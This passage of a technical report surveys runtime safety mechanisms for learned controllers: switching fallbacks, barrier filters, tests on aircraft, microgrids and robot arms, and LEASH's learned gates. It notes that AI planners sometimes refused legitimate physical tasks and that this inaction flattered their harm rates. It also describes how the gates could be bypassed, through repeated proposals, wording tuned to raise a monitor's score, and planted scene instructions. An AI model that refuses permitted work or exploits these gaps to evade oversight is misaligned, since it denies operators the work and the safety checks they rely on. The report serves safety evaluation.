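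Switching is usually easier to prove safe because engineers can verify a fixed manoeuvre, a monitor and a switch separately, then combine the results. For a filter that relies on a stored formula, the hard part is finding a barrier function that covers a large part of the safe states. The basic safety proof for such a filter doesn't need a fallback, but Hobbs and colleagues recommend one in case the calculation finds no permitted command.

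A filter can also take its safe set from a fallback's predicted path. It then has to calculate how a change in the current command would alter every point on that path, which is expensive for a machine with many variables. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, avoid this calculation by blending two commands:

$$u=(1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{des}}+\lambda\,u_{\text{fallback}},\qquad \lambda=e^{-\beta\max(0,h)}$$

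Here $h$ is the smallest safety margin along the fallback's path, and $\beta$ sets how late the blending begins. At the edge of the safe set, $\lambda$ is 1 and the fallback has full control. The blended command takes little computation, but it isn't necessarily the smallest change that would keep the machine safe.

Switching designs also need a rule for giving control back to the learned controller. In the traditional Simplex design, the fallback keeps control for good, which is safe but may end the mission. If the program hands control back as soon as the danger has passed, a car near its limit could alternate between braking and accelerating many times a second. The guarantee still holds, but the switching wears out parts and is unpleasant for passengers.

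Phan and colleagues propose two rules to avoid repeated switching between the learned controller and the fallback. The program can simulate the learned controller for a number of steps and return control only if no new switch would occur, or it can wait until the machine is a set distance inside the switching boundary. Auto GCAS holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

How often the fallback has to act also depends on how developers trained the network. Phan and colleagues used two learning algorithms to train controllers to balance a pendulum. For some networks, the fallback replaced each dangerous action during training, and the network learned from the replacement. These networks produced a dangerous action in all 1,000 test runs, while networks trained with a penalty for each dangerous action produced none. A network trained with a fallback can come to depend on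 it, so developers should also count how often the fallback intervenes.

### Tests on aircraft and a power network

Collins Aerospace and its partners demonstrated an architecture based on the 2017 edition of ASTM F3269, using a taxiing network. Cofer lists several different monitors of system safety and critical components that software tools generated from formal specifications. According to Collins Aerospace, the demonstration ran on Boeing's Deep Taxi platform with a simulated defect in the network, and the monitoring system intervened and kept the aircraft safe. This shows that engineers can build the architecture and that it can contain a planted defect. Neither summary gives the number of runs, so the demonstration provides little evidence of how often the architecture would fail.

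Collins and Boeing later applied the idea to collision avoidance in flight. A neural network and a conventional backup planner each proposed a route around an intruding aircraft. A separate program predicted the intruder's path and the path that each plan would produce, then assessed these paths and chose a plan. The scenarios in Cofer's 2023 presentation include encounters from various directions, a moving storm cell, and a network that the engineers had deliberately made defective. The defective network is the most useful scenario for an approver, because a good network may never trigger the fallback. The presentation doesn't give success rates.

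In *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, Damare, Roy and colleagues tested a switching design called Bb-Simplex on a simulated microgrid, a small local power grid with solar panels, a battery and a diesel generator. A neural network controlled the solar panels' voltage, which had to stay within 3% of 480 volts. The fallback was a droop controller, a standard formula for regulating voltage.

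Every 3.2 milliseconds, the program estimates the value of a barrier function one step ahead and subtracts the largest possible error in that estimate. If the result is zero or less, the fallback takes over. The program also switches to the fallback if the state is so close to its operating limits that the error bound might not hold. Evaluating this formula takes much less computing than working out every state the grid could reach.

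Damare and colleagues then attacked the network by altering its starting states. From 100,000 starts they found five successful attacks, all of which caused a voltage violation when the network was in sole control. None did with Bb-Simplex. Because five cases is a small sample, the main evidence is the proof, and the tests mostly confirm that the software behaves as proved. The proof assumes an exact model without noise, and the researchers ran the tests in an industry-standard simulator, not on a physical grid.

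While the fallback was in control, the program retrained the network on its mistakes. With the two rules that were more cautious about returning control, the retrained network no longer failed from any of the five states. It still needs the fallback because it could fail from other states, just as KataGo learned to resist known attacks and then lost to new ones.

Singletary and colleagues tested their blending method, Guardrails, on a full-size aircraft, the X-62A VISTA, in September 2024. The VISTA is a modified F-16 that an AI can fly, but in these tests a human pilot tried to break the limits. The fallback was a level 180-degree turn. Over five flights, Guardrails completed all 14 test points, which covered limits on altitude, position and acceleration, alone and in combination. In one test, the pilot repeatedly tried for ten minutes to cross a virtual fence and an altitude floor but could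 not.

The aircraft stayed within its altitude and position limits throughout, but it exceeded its 4 g acceleration limit by fractions of a g because it responded less exactly than the model predicted. Guardrails enforced that limit by capping the command, and a larger margin could have prevented the overshoot. Near the altitude limits, the aircraft bobbed up and down as control alternated between the pilot and the fallback. The researchers could have reduced this by giving the pilot less control there, but chose not to.

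If the 14 points were independent random trials, zero failures would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 19%. The points were deliberate attempts to cause a failure, so they are more informative than 14 ordinary flights. The mathematics is the same for a pilot and a network, but a network might send commands that change faster than a pilot's hand can move, and test parts of the aircraft model that these flights did not.

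Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System*, analysed an earlier proposal for a flight test with additional layers of protection. A neural network would fly an aircraft into formation with another, while a filter would prevent collisions and keep the aircraft inside its airspace. If the aircraft left a restricted range of flight conditions, separate safety trips would switch off both the network and the filter. A safety pilot could also take over at any time.

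### When the fallback is too cautious

A fallback can be safe and still make the learned controller useless. With 30 m left at 20 m/s, the braking car can no longer stop, so a fallback that only brakes must take over long before that point. But the car could still avoid a narrow obstacle by moving 2 m sideways, which takes 1.2 seconds and 24 m at a sideways acceleration of 4 m/s² with the same 0.2-second delay. A learned controller that swerves well would never get to use those last 20 m.

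Miller and colleagues make the same objection more generally. A switching rule based on one fallback's safe set excludes any state that only the learned controller could get out of. They trained a network to choose when to switch, rewarding it for using the untrusted controller and penalising any violation so heavily that no later reward could offset it. In simulations of cars and aircraft following a leader, this network often used the untrusted controller over 50% more than standard look-ahead methods did. In two of the five scenarios, however, one of the standard methods used it more.

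Their theorem guarantees safety only if training finds the best possible switching rule, and the weaker results in those two scenarios suggest that it sometimes didn't. The researchers selected their rules from networks that had been safe in test runs, so an operator who adopted one would again be relying on a neural network's clean test record, which is the problem the fallback was supposed to solve.

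Auto GCAS's designers used a pilot study to keep the system from intervening too early. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary recovery would probably make pilots turn the system off. In the 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the designers concluded that a recovery would not bother pilots if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. They also ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. For low flying, pilots can select smaller safety margins, which give them less protection.

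In microgrid tests, Damare and colleagues measured how early Bb-Simplex switches by replacing the network with a controller that kept raising the voltage. On average, Bb-Simplex switched to the fallback about three steps, or 9 milliseconds, before a violation would have occurred. In 100 ordinary runs, the neural network never triggered the fallback, so the operator kept the full benefit of the network, which brought the voltage to its target in 84 milliseconds on average, compared with 116 for the fallback. After an attack, the network regained control in 26 to 58 milliseconds on average, depending on the return rule.

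Guardrails did less well on this measure because it began to act relatively far from the altitude floor. Singletary and colleagues suggest using better fallback manoeuvres or starting the blending later. Adding manoeuvres can also help, since a state is safe if at least one of them would work. A collision-avoidance system for fighter aircraft checks nine. In a car that could either brake or swerve, the learned controller could keep driving until just before the last workable manoeuvre stopped being possible, provided that the car's sensors could confirm that the next lane was empty.

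## Testing the safety mechanism itself

The proof behind a fallback or a safety filter relies on many assumptions about the sensors, the brakes, the computer's timing and the list of things to avoid, but none about the learned controller. Testers can check these assumptions by breaking them one at a time and measuring what happens.

### What a wrong assumption costs

The braking car makes a convenient test case. It travels at 20 m/s, and its fallback must take over once the obstacle is less than about 46.9 m away. Suppose the sensor reads every distance 10% too long. When it reads 46.9 m, the obstacle is really 42.6 m away. If the reading is just above the limit, the program allows one more control cycle of acceleration. After that cycle and the 0.2-second brake delay, the car is doing 20.2 m/s with 36.6 m left, and it hits the obstacle at

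$$\sqrt{20.2^2-2\times 5\times 36.6}\approx 6.5\ \text{m/s}$$

The program followed its rule exactly. The table compares this error with three others, each on its own and with the same unlucky timing.

| What the program assumes | What is true | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| The distance reading is right | It is 10% too long | 6.5 m/s |
| The speed reading is right | It is 10% too low | 9.1 m/s |
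| The brakes respond in 0.2 s | They take 0.5 s | 7.8 m/s |
| The brakes slow the car by 5 m/s² | They manage 4 m/s² | 9.0 m/s |

An error in speed does more harm than the same percentage error in distance, because braking distance grows with the square of speed.

If engineers can show that the distance reading is never more than 10% too long, they can restore the guarantee by switching at a reading of 51.6 m. The car will then brake earlier than it needs to. If the same sensor sometimes reads 10% too short, the car will start braking 57.3 m from the obstacle, about 10 m sooner than necessary.

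To find the limit, testers compare the sensor's readings with surveyed distances across the whole operating domain and record the largest error, not the average. They should include surfaces known to cause errors, such as repeated stripes, which could make a stereo camera read 30 m as 40 m and so exceed a 10% margin. If 3,000 independent approaches produce no larger error, testers can conclude by the $3/n$ rule, with 95% confidence, that at most one approach in 1,000 exceeds the limit. They should also add the error to the readings on purpose, first in simulation and then on a track with a soft target, because the installed software may have faults that the calculation leaves out. The brakes need similar tests with worn pads, a full load and a wet surface.

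### One fault that disables both

Suppose the controller makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours, and the safety mechanism misses one such error in 1,000. If the two fail independently, an accident happens once in a million hours. Now suppose that a tenth of the controller's errors come from a sensor fault that also blinds the mechanism. With $r$ for the controller's error rate, $m$ for the share of errors the mechanism misses, and $c$ for the share with a common cause, the accident rate is

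$$r\,[\,c+(1-c)\,m\,]=\frac{1}{1{,}000}\,[\,0.1+0.9\times 0.001\,]\approx\frac{1}{10{,}000}\ \text{per hour}$$

That is a hundred times worse than the independent figure. Improving the mechanism hardly helps, because the shared fault causes nearly all the accidents. Even if the mechanism missed only one ordinary error in a million, the rate would still be about one accident in 10,000 hours. The common share has to fall to 0.1% before the accident rate comes within a factor of two of the independent figure.

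Engineers cannot establish a share this small by waiting for errors in service. They would need to observe about 3,000 controller errors, none sharing a cause with a failure of the safety mechanism, which would take three million hours at one error per 1,000 hours. Instead, they have to argue from the design, by giving the mechanism its own sensors, power and computer, and then look for links to the controller that they overlooked.

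In some recent robot designs, the safety filter and the controller use the same camera. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) describes physical tests in which one depth camera supplies images to both, although the controller also has a camera on the wrist. If someone knocked the shared camera's mount, both could misplace the obstacle. *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (Yoo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) goes further by training a network to filter a wheeled robot's commands using only the robot's speed and the same camera that its navigation network uses. The training examples came from a barrier filter with access to true positions in simulation. That filter leaves a margin for errors in a pedestrian's estimated speed, but Yoo and colleagues do not regard this as a probabilistic guarantee, and the network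 that imitates the filter has no proof of its own.

A filter can also depend on the controller being right. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes KNOWS, a filter for robot arms that treats everything as an obstacle except the object the robot is supposed to touch. KNOWS identifies that object from the controller's attention, the internal weights that indicate which parts of the image influence the action. This takes less than a millisecond. But if the controller reaches for a wine glass instead of a bowl, and its attention is on the glass, the filter stops treating the glass as an obstacle. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the filter's effectiveness depends on the quality of the controller.

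Testers can inject faults to look for causes that make the controller and the safety mechanism fail together. They can cover the lens, freeze the last image, shift the camera mount by a few centimetres, delay the video or interrupt the power. For each fault, they record whether the controller errs and whether the mechanism still works. A frozen image deserves particular attention because it looks ordinary, so a monitor that checks only for unfamiliar images will not detect it.

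### Barrier filters on robot arms

In 2026 several groups added filters to vision-language-action models without retraining them. Most tested their filters with the π0.5 model on SafeLIBERO, which adds obstacles to the LIBERO tabletop tasks.

*VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) protects the whole arm and anything it holds. It builds a three-dimensional map of occupied space from depth measurements, then computes a barrier function by solving Poisson's equation. This function is smooth, zero on the surface of every obstacle and positive in free space. The filter enforces the barrier condition at hundreds of points on the arm and the held object. It also thickens each obstacle by the spacing between those points, so that an obstacle cannot fit through the gaps. Computing the function on a 1 cm grid over the whole workspace took 262 milliseconds, which is too slow for moving obstacles.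 *VLPSA* therefore combines a 3 cm grid for the workspace with a 1 cm grid around the task, which reduced the time to 8.5 milliseconds.

Agarwal covers the gripper, wrist and forearm with five ellipsoids and the obstacle with a sixth. A vision-language model names the obstacle at the start of each run, a detector locates it, and the filter follows it by tracking points in the image. KNOWS also uses ellipsoids but protects only the robot's hand.

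| Filter | Protected parts | Obstacles | Collisions without filter | Collisions with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLPSA | Whole arm and held object | Fixed | 76.9% | 8.8% |
| Multi-link filter | Gripper, wrist, forearm | Mostly moving | 65.6% | 27.3% |
| KNOWS | Hand | Moving | 76.3% | 26.9% |

The figures for KNOWS are averages over its four sets of tasks. The rows can't be used to rank the filters, because the studies used different obstacles and counted collisions differently. VLPSA raised collision avoidance from 23.1% to 91.2%. Its task success also rose, from 49.1% to 55.5%, because a collision can end a task. The multi-link filter left task success about the same, at 61.4% compared with 62.9%.

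Agarwal tested a small physical arm, which touched the obstacle in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. Wilkinson and colleagues ran VLPSA on a physical arm while a person and a ball repeatedly got in its way. The barrier function stayed positive throughout one continuous trial, in which the arm completed two tasks. This shows that the filter can keep up with real sensors, but one trial is too few to give a useful collision rate.

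*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) tests a more flexible design. The user writes what to avoid, such as "avoid the milk box", and a learned critic estimates whether the proposed action will lead to a violation. If so, the filter picks another action. One version of the filter received the objects' true positions, and another had to work from camera images. Each version ran in the same 50 scenes per task.

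| Task and filter | No filter | Given positions | From images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a block, one filter for all instructions | 76% | 46% | 46% |
| Moving a block, one filter per object | 76% | 48% | 56% |
| Wiping a table, one filter for all instructions | 84% | 48% | 72% |
| Wiping a table, one filter per object | 84% | 18% | 58% |

The numbers are collision rates. Three of the four filters allowed more collisions when they worked from images. The fourth, the general filter in the block task, had the same collision rate, but task success fell from 60% to 40%. In the wiping task, the unfiltered robot wiped 62% of the dirt, while no filtered version wiped more than 15%.

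### Why collisions remain

Bad perception causes only some of the remaining collisions. To separate the causes, Agarwal replaced camera estimates with true values step by step in simulations where the obstacle moves 300 mm.

| Information given to the filter | Collisions |
|---|---|
| No filter in use | 46.0% |
| Shape and motion estimated from images | 22.4% |
| Shape from images, true motion | 20.2% |
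| True shape and true motion | 18.4% |

Collisions still occurred in 18.4% of runs when the filter had perfect information. The filter does not protect the elbow or upper arm, and it only approximates how the arm's links will move when the hand receives a command. When the calculation finds no permitted command, the software runs the controller's original one. An approver should ask what any filter does in this case, and testers can check by boxing in the arm and logging which command it executes. KNOWS stops the arm instead, which is better for a fixed obstacle but may not help if a person is moving towards the arm.

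The measured collision rate also depends on how a collision is defined. Agarwal counted a run as a collision if the obstacle moved more than 1 mm from where it should be, even without a recorded contact. The rate falls from 65.6% to 27.3% under that definition, and from 53.9% to 13.2% when only recorded contacts count. Averages can also hide rare mistakes. In 6 of 624 runs, the vision-language model gave the obstacle a plausible but wrong name, and the filter protected a different object.

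VLPSA leaves fewer gaps in coverage, and its proof includes the held object. Without the points on that object, collision avoidance was 76.7% instead of 91.2%. The proof requires a map that never underestimates an obstacle, and it assumes that the object stays fixed in the gripper. Wilkinson and colleagues give three reasons for the collisions that remained in simulation, where the depth measurements had no noise:

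- The sensors never saw some obstacles.
- Some held objects slipped a long way inside the gripper.
- The simulator's collision shapes extend beyond the visible objects. Contact with these invisible margins disturbed the arm, which then no longer followed its commanded speed as the proof requires.

The last reason is partly a fault of the simulator, but a real arm may also stop following its commands accurately when it brushes against something. Testers can push the arm during a run and measure the difference between its commanded and actual speed. They can also use slippery objects and hide one obstacle behind another.

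If an obstacle approaches too fast, the arm's joints cannot move quickly enough to avoid it, so no filter can prevent the collision. The operating domain must therefore specify a maximum speed for people and objects near the robot.

### Corrections that lead to unfamiliar states

A safety filter can prevent every collision and still stop the robot from doing its job. When the filter changes a command, it can move the robot to a position that wasn't in the controller's training data, where the controller is more likely to make mistakes. The controller's own small errors have the same effect, but the filter's corrections can be much larger.

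*Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) measured this on a physical arm with an obstacle directly in its path. The arm had to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer. Each version of the controller was trained on 50 ordinary demonstrations plus 150 that differed between versions. The table gives the results for π0.5 over 20 runs per task.

| Additional demonstrations | Filter | Runs without collision | Sponge in basket | Drawer closed |
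|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Off | 0% | 30% | 45% |
| Ordinary | On | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Varied paths, no obstacle in the way | On | 100% | 65% | 75% |
| Several ways around an obstacle | On | 100% | 75% | 90% |

With ordinary training data, the filter prevented the collisions but also nearly all the successes. InteR-VLA, the method Huang and colleagues propose, keeps the same filter and changes the demonstrations. People show the robot several ways of doing the task, such as passing to the left, to the right or above. The controller can then continue from many of the places where a correction might leave it. The variety of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. In the sponge task, the two varied sets still gave success rates of 50% and 60% with 50 additional demonstrations instead of 150.

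The mathematical argument compares distributions of states. Let $p_0$ describe the states in ordinary demonstrations, $p_\nu$ those in the varied ones, and $p_S$ those that the robot visits with the filter on. If $p_\nu$ is closer to $p_S$ than $p_0$ is, then any mixture with a share $\beta>0$ of varied demonstrations is also closer:

$$\mathrm{TV}\big((1-\beta)\,p_0+\beta\,p_\nu,\ p_S\big)<\mathrm{TV}(p_0,\,p_S)$$

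Here TV is the total variation distance, which measures how much two distributions differ. The result follows from the triangle inequality, but it assumes $p_S$ is fixed. Retraining changes the controller and therefore the states it visits, so the experiments are better evidence for the method than this result is.

The varied demonstrations could not replace the filter. When the researchers switched it off, the retrained controllers avoided the obstacle in 65% to 80% of runs with familiar obstacles, and in only 35% to 50% with unfamiliar ones.

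The filter's own record looks better than those in the simulations. It had no collisions in 240 runs with familiar obstacles, across both tasks, two models and three sets of demonstrations. If these runs were independent, that result would still be consistent with a collision rate of up to 1.2%. The tests were also easier in one respect, because each run had only one obstacle, on the path of the part of the robot that the filter protects.

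An operator who adds a filter therefore needs to repeat the task tests with the filter on and obstacles in the robot's way. The most useful figure is safe success, the share of runs in which the robot finishes the task without a violation, because the collision rate alone would make the second row of the table look perfect.

### Hazards that geometry cannot express

A robot can drop a phone into a bowl of water without colliding with anything. If its path is clear and the gripper opens at the intended place, a barrier filter will not intervene. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) calls avoiding such hazards semantic safety, because it depends on what objects are and how people use them. Its examples of hazards include serving peanuts to someone with an allergy and leaving a blanket on a space heater. The harm can come long after the action, and nobody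 can list all the dangerous combinations.

RoboRisk, a benchmark from November 2026, tests robots for hazards of this kind. In it, a general-purpose AI model receives an instruction and camera images and directs a robot arm step by step. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides RoboRisk's tasks into five groups.

| What the robot must do | Example | Simulated tasks | Physical tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
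| Refuse a harmful task | Put a phone in a bowl of water | 29 | 3 |
| Find a safe way to do a harmless task | Move a cup when a laptop is in the way | 21 | 4 |
| React to a sudden event | Stop when a cat jumps into the basket | 15 | 2 |
| Ignore instructions planted in the scene | A note tells the robot to put a power bank in water | 12 | 2 |
| Remember earlier information | Don't hand over a pan that was just heated | 15 | 2 |

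People judged the outcome of every run. The simulator had the exact position of every object, and programs checked for events such as a device entering a liquid. Zhu and colleagues used these checks only as a reference because they could not define every hazard in advance. This is good evidence that better sensors alone won't solve the problem.

RoboRisk counts dangerous behaviour as harm even if it damages nothing, such as carrying milk over a power strip. By this definition, the six models caused harm in 9% to 77% of runs. This range combines simulated and physical tests. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, over 276 simulated runs, and Grok 4.7 had the highest, over 13 physical runs.

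### Three learned gates

Zhu and colleagues then added LEASH, a layer of software between the model that plans the robot's actions and the robot. It has a written safety policy and three gates:

- The task gate checks the instruction against the current camera images before planning starts. It can end the task.
- The action gate checks every action that the planner proposes. If it rejects one, the planner has to propose another or stop.
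- The commit gate pauses a longer movement just before the gripper opens or the robot pours something, since the scene may have changed after the movement began.

Each gate sends the images and the proposal to Jev, an AI model that returns a safety score between 0 and 1. The gate allows the proposal if the score exceeds 0.5 for tasks and actions, or 0.3 for the commit gate.

| Planner | Setting | Harm without LEASH | Harm with LEASH | Safe success without | Safe success with |
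|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Simulation | 11.2% | 0% | 79.0% | 80.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Simulation | 18.5% | 1.4% | 72.1% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Simulation | 9.1% | 5.8% | 75.0% | 79.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Simulation | 61.2% | 12.7% | 23.2% | 51.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Physical | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 | 9 of 13 | 11 of 13 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Physical | 5 of 13 | 0 of 13 | 6 of 13 | 11 of 13 |
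| Claude Opus 5.5 | Physical | 3 of 13 | 0 of 13 | 7 of 13 | 11 of 13 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Physical | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 | 8 of 13 | 11 of 13 |
| Grok 4.7 | Physical | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 3 of 13 | 7 of 13 |

Harm fell and safe success rose in every row. But 13 runs without harm are consistent with a harm rate of up to 21%. GPT-6 Astra's 276 simulated runs without harm put the upper bound on its harm rate at about 1%, or 3% if the three runs of each task always have the same outcome. LEASH added less than 2% to the time per run for the two best-protected planners in simulation.

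The four planners with 11 safe successes failed the same two physical tasks, moving a cleaver around a hand and passing a knife to a person. They often did not start the movement. Such inaction improves a planner's harm rate. Dream, a commercial robot control service that Zhu and colleagues also tested, caused no harm in 39 simulated runs but had a safe success rate of only 28%.

### What guarantee remains

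The control software around the planner is ordinary code, so engineers can verify that no action reaches the robot without a gate's approval. But a learned model makes the gate's decision, and it can be wrong about an unfamiliar image. LEASH therefore lacks the guarantee that a barrier filter provides.

The results also don't show how much the gates contributed, because the planners with LEASH received 13 written rules as well as the gates, while those without it received no safety policy. Based on the logs, the rules seem to have contributed too. In simulation, the task gate blocked about half of the harmful tasks, and the planner refused the rest. Zhu and colleagues considered it too expensive to test each part separately.

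More than 99.9% of the actions that the gates approved for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol were reportedly safe. It is hard to judge the gates from this figure without knowing how often the planners proposed something unsafe. If only one proposal in 2,000 were unsafe, a gate that approved everything would reach 99.95%. A better test is to give each gate proposals that people have already judged unsafe and count how many it blocks.

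Tabbara and colleagues showed eleven vision-language models images of robots at work and asked whether the robot had disturbed an object it was supposed to avoid. The most accurate model overall recognised 56.4% of the violations, and two models recognised none. They did not test Jev, so the results do not measure LEASH's performance, but they show that a capable general model can be a poor judge of physical safety.

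Repeated proposals create another weakness. Suppose a gate wrongly approves 5% of unsafe actions, and a stubborn planner proposes ten variations of the same one. If the gate's errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

$$1-0.95^{10}\approx 40\%$$

This may help explain why weak planners still caused harm with LEASH, although some of that harm came from clumsy movements, such as hitting the table. A barrier filter could prevent many of these movements, so the two kinds of protection work well together.

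The planner and the gates can also fail for the same reasons, because they use the same camera images and the same 13 rules. A hidden bowl of water or a missing rule affects both. RoboRisk tests planted instructions with fixed texts, including a claim that safety checks are disabled. But an attacker could search for wording or a pattern that raises Jev's score, so testers should try the same before relying on the gates.

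### Protection from outside or safety by design

Zhu and colleagues argue for a separate safety layer because it works with models that the operator can't retrain. It can protect a new commercial model on the day of its release, and the operator can change the rules without modifying the model. Tabbara and colleagues add that safety requirements differ between users and places even for the same task, so no developer can build all of them in.

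Sinha and colleagues argue that safety is "an end-to-end design problem" that developers can't put off until the robot is capable. They want training data that includes failures and rare dangers, models that remember relevant events, and hardware that does less damage when control fails. Soft surfaces, for example, reduce harm to people whatever the software does. Sensors matter too, because even good guardrails can't help a robot with no sense of smell tell that milk has gone off. They support guardrails as a final layer that complements a safe design. They suggest that a robot that does everything may need guardrails that are "safety generalists", with an understanding as broad as the robot's. Building one could be almost as hard as making the robot itself safe.

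The experiments partly support both sides. In the InteR-VLA tests, the arms still collided in at least a fifth of runs after retraining alone, and adding the filter stopped those collisions. But the filter helped little until the researchers changed the training, and LEASH worked far better with good planners than with bad ones. An outside layer also needs access to the robot's commands. Zhu and colleagues could not add LEASH to two commercial robot services because they could not modify the software around those services.

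Which position is more convincing depends on how much the operator can restrict the robot's work. An arm that moves sealed boxes behind a fence poses few hazards beyond collisions and dropped loads, and engineers can specify those and enforce limits from outside the controller with separate sensors. A household robot may encounter phones, medicines and children on the same day. It still benefits from external protection against collisions, but its handling of everything else depends on learned judgement, either in the controller or in the gate that checks it. An operator who cannot accept that can restrict the permitted objects and tasks until engineers can specify the remaining hazards.
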